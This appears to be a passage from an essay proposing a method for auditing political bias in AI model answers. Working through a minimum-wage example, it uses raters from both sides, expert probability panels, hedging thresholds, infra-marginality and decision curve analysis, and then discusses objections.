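NewsBench's rules for extracting claims are a good start. Each claim has to make sense on its own, be specific enough to check, make a single assertion and keep the answer's meaning. The auditor should also record the model's wording. Shortening "critics say it might push up restaurant prices" to "it pushes up restaurant prices" turns a hedged claim into a flat one and removes evidence about the model's threshold for asserting it. Omissions need a separate check. Before reading any answers, experts could list the main points that a good answer might include, such as the effect on teenagers' working hours.

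### Sorting the claims

Nine raters now apply the sorting test to each claim. Three are on the left, three on the right and three on neither side. A separate panel of economists, also politically mixed, estimates the probability that each factual claim is true.

| Claim | How the model put it | Raters' sorting | Panel's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minimum wage should rise | Flatly | 9 evaluative | None |
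| The current minimum isn't a living wage | Flatly | 5 mixed, 3 factual, 1 evaluative | Depends on the definition |
| A $2 rise wouldn't cost jobs | Flatly | 8 factual, 1 mixed | 75% |
| A $2 rise would push up restaurant prices | Hedged, as critics' view | 9 factual | 75% |
| Nobody who works full-time should be poor | Flatly | 9 evaluative | None |

The rater who called the jobs claim mixed asks how small a job loss counts as no loss. The auditor can rewrite the claim as "a $2 rise would reduce low-wage employment by less than 1%", and the panel's 75% applies to that version. For the living wage claim, the auditor can specify a standard, such as the cost of rent, food and transport for one adult in a particular county. All nine raters may agree that the rewritten claim is factual, but the auditor should still report that they disagreed about the original and that all three "factual" votes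 came from raters on the left.

Such splits will probably be common, since the sorting errors in Pew's survey partly followed party lines. In *Fact-opinion differentiation*, Mettler and Mondak found that knowledge and education mostly reduced random mistakes and had little effect on partisan ones. The auditor therefore needs well-informed raters from both sides.

### Accuracy by side

For accuracy, the auditor uses only claims the panel considers settled, meaning at least 95% likely to be true or at least 95% likely to be false. One question won't produce enough of them, so the auditor adds claims from other questions about the economy. Suppose this gives two groups of similar difficulty, with 100 claims on which the truth suits the left and 100 on which it suits the right. The model judges 92 of the first group correctly and 84 of the second.

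*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of scoring in economics, starting with 10,490 published findings about cause and effect. Without having seen the results, four AI models predicted what a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect. The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings. The published result matched the interventionist's expectation in 507 of these and the market supporter's in 371.

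Lee and colleagues then asked 20 models to predict each result. On average, the models were right on 70.3% of the findings that favoured intervention and 59.8% of those that favoured the market. Seventeen models did better on the pro-intervention findings, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did slightly better on the pro-market ones. When the researchers matched findings by subject and difficulty, the average gap shrank only from 10.5 to 9.5 points, though the difficulty ratings came from another AI model.

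An audit that only counted how many answers favoured each side would have missed this gap. Among predictions that matched either side's expectation, 59.5% favoured intervention, close to the 57.7% of results that did. The averages imply about 151 errors on results that favoured intervention and 149 on results that favoured the other side, so the error rates differ because the second group is smaller. A model that had learned which side published findings usually favour could produce this pattern without any political preference. The proposed audit therefore uses equal numbers of claims for each side and tells the model that the numbers are equal. It also relies on a panel's view of all the research, whereas Lee and colleagues treated the result of a single paper as the truth.

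### Thresholds by side

In the minimum-wage answer, the jobs claim and the prices claim are equally probable, but the left's claim appears without a hedge and the right's with one. One pair is weak evidence, so the auditor needs many claims to estimate how probable each side's claims must be before they appear unhedged. These claims should be probable but not settled, and should do similar harm if wrong. Suppose there are 400 for each side, with 100 at each of four probabilities.

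| Panel's probability | Left's claims stated flatly | Right's claims stated flatly |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| 70% | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| 80% | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| 90% | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

We define the threshold as the probability at which the model states half the claims without hedging. It is 65% for the left's claims and 82.5% for the right's.

Checking how often the model's flat statements are true may seem simpler, but it can be misleading about the model's standards of evidence. If its flat statements for the right were true more often, it would seem to demand more evidence for them, even if it held both sides to the same standard. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example of this problem in police searches. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying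 contraband, and black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Police search everyone whose chance is at least 10%. Their searches succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% for black drivers, which looks like a lower standard for searching black drivers, even though the standard is the same.

The same thing can happen with claims. Suppose a model states without hedging every claim it considers more than 70% likely to be true. If most of the left's claims above that threshold are near certain and most of the right's are barely above it, the claims it states from the left will be true more often than those from the right. The model would seem stricter with the left even though its threshold is the same for both sides.

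Simoiu and colleagues dealt with this by estimating the thresholds and the spread of probabilities together, and applied the method to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) points out that the method is hard to carry out and its results depend partly on the statistical model's assumptions. Auditing an AI is easier because the panel supplies a probability for each claim.

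The auditor can also ask the model for its own probabilities and use them to estimate the thresholds again. Suppose the new thresholds are 70% and 80%. The gap has shrunk from 17.5 points to 10, so part of it came from the probabilities the model gives the claims, and the rest from how probable a claim must be before the model drops a hedge. The signal detection and evidence-swap tests can check these results.

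### Values and cost ratios

The model's answer contains two value judgements in its own voice: the opening "Yes" and "Nobody who works full-time should be poor." Like Peters and colleagues' judges, the auditor can ask whether an answer presents one side's reasoning as established or attributes it to the people who hold it. "Supporters argue that nobody who works full-time should be poor" would pass. The original would also pass if the user had asked for a speech in favour of a rise.

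Next, the auditor shows supporters and opponents of a rise how the answer describes their view. Suppose 82% of supporters call the description fair, but only 51% of opponents do. Many opponents object that the answer mentions restaurant prices but leaves out their belief that workers and employers should be free to agree on a wage. That omission is a defect in how the model presents values, and the audit should report it separately from any factual error.

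The last step is to show how well the model's flat statements serve users who weigh mistakes differently. Medicine has a method for this called decision curve analysis. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. By the threshold formula, he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Researchers plot a test's benefit at many such thresholds instead of choosing one for every patient. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest labelling the graph's axes "benefit" and "preference".

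For a chatbot, let *T* be the number of true claims it states flatly, *F* the number of false ones, and *r* how many times worse a wrong flat statement is than a wrong silence. The benefit is

*T* − *r* × *F*.

If the panel's probabilities are right, 211 of the model's 270 flat statements that favor the left are true and 59 are false. Of its 150 flat statements that favor the right, 124 are true and 26 are false.

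| *r* | Benefit, left's claims | Benefit, right's claims | Best possible for either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 98 | 200 |
| 4 | −25 | 20 | 50 |
| 9 | −320 | −110 | 0 |

Readers can agree that the model's thresholds are unequal and still disagree about which side's claims it handles worse. A reader who thinks withholding a true claim is as bad as stating a false one will conclude that it handles the right's claims worse, because it holds back many that are probably true. One who thinks stating a false claim is four times as bad will conclude that it handles the left's claims worse, because it states too many doubtful ones.

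### Objections

Developers may train their models to do well on the audit without otherwise improving them. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* cites a study of the ranking site ChatBot Arena, which found that OpenAI, Meta and Google tested many versions privately and published only the best scores. Goldfarb and colleagues keep their questions secret to prevent such gaming, and regularly replace about a third of them. But secret questions also prevent outsiders from checking whether the audit is fair. One compromise is to use each set of questions once and then publish it.

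If the audit uses fresh questions, a developer can raise the accuracy score only by making the model more accurate. A developer could equalise the thresholds by training the model to hedge every answer, but the benefit would then fall to zero at every cost ratio, and readers who want direct answers would notice. The value checks are easier to game, because a model can learn to put "supporters argue" in front of a one-sided case. Asking people on both sides whether the answer is fair should catch some of these cases.

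The sorting is itself political, and even careful researchers change their minds about it. Mettler and Mondak counted "ISIS lost a significant portion of its territory" as a factual statement in their survey, but later decided it was borderline because "significant" is subjective. The auditor can calculate the results three times, using the left raters' sorting, the right raters' sorting and only the claims that everyone called factual. If the model's accuracy gap is 11, 5 and 8 points, its direction is the same each time and only its size is uncertain. If the direction changes with the sorting, the audit hasn't found a gap on that topic that both sides should accept.

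The experts may share a political lean, and the proposal only partly addresses this. Goldfarb and colleagues recruit experts from both parties, but admit that expert consensus isn't objective truth and that an equally qualified panel might reach different verdicts. When experts disagree deeply, a larger group applies the same guidelines and takes a majority vote if necessary. A panel with a 60–40 political split could then decide every partisan dispute in the same direction. A better audit would also publish the minority's probabilities and score the models against them.

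That doesn't help when nearly everyone in a field has the same politics. An auditor may not find enough qualified dissenters, and can't tell from the consensus alone whether it comes from the evidence or from shared values. Better AI judges don't solve this either. In Goldfarb and colleagues' tests, a judge that used the experts' standards agreed with the experts about which sources were bad much more closely than one that wrote its own standards (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 against 0.03). This shows that an AI model can learn to apply the experts' standards, but it doesn't show that those standards are right.

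The objection that settled questions are unrepresentative also remains largely unanswered. The audit can score accuracy only on questions where the panel is sure, but most arguments about the minimum wage are over questions economists are unsure about. A model could treat both sides' settled claims equally well and still favor one side on the open questions. The threshold estimates cover some open questions, but they depend on the panel's probabilities, which are hardest to check there.

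Forecasts offer a partial check. Before a state raises its minimum wage by $2, the auditor could ask the model and the panel how likely low-wage employment is to fall by more than 1% over the following year, then compare their answers with the official figures. Employment changes for other reasons too, so the figures would test the forecast more directly than they would test the claim about wages. The figures would also take more than a year to arrive, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model.
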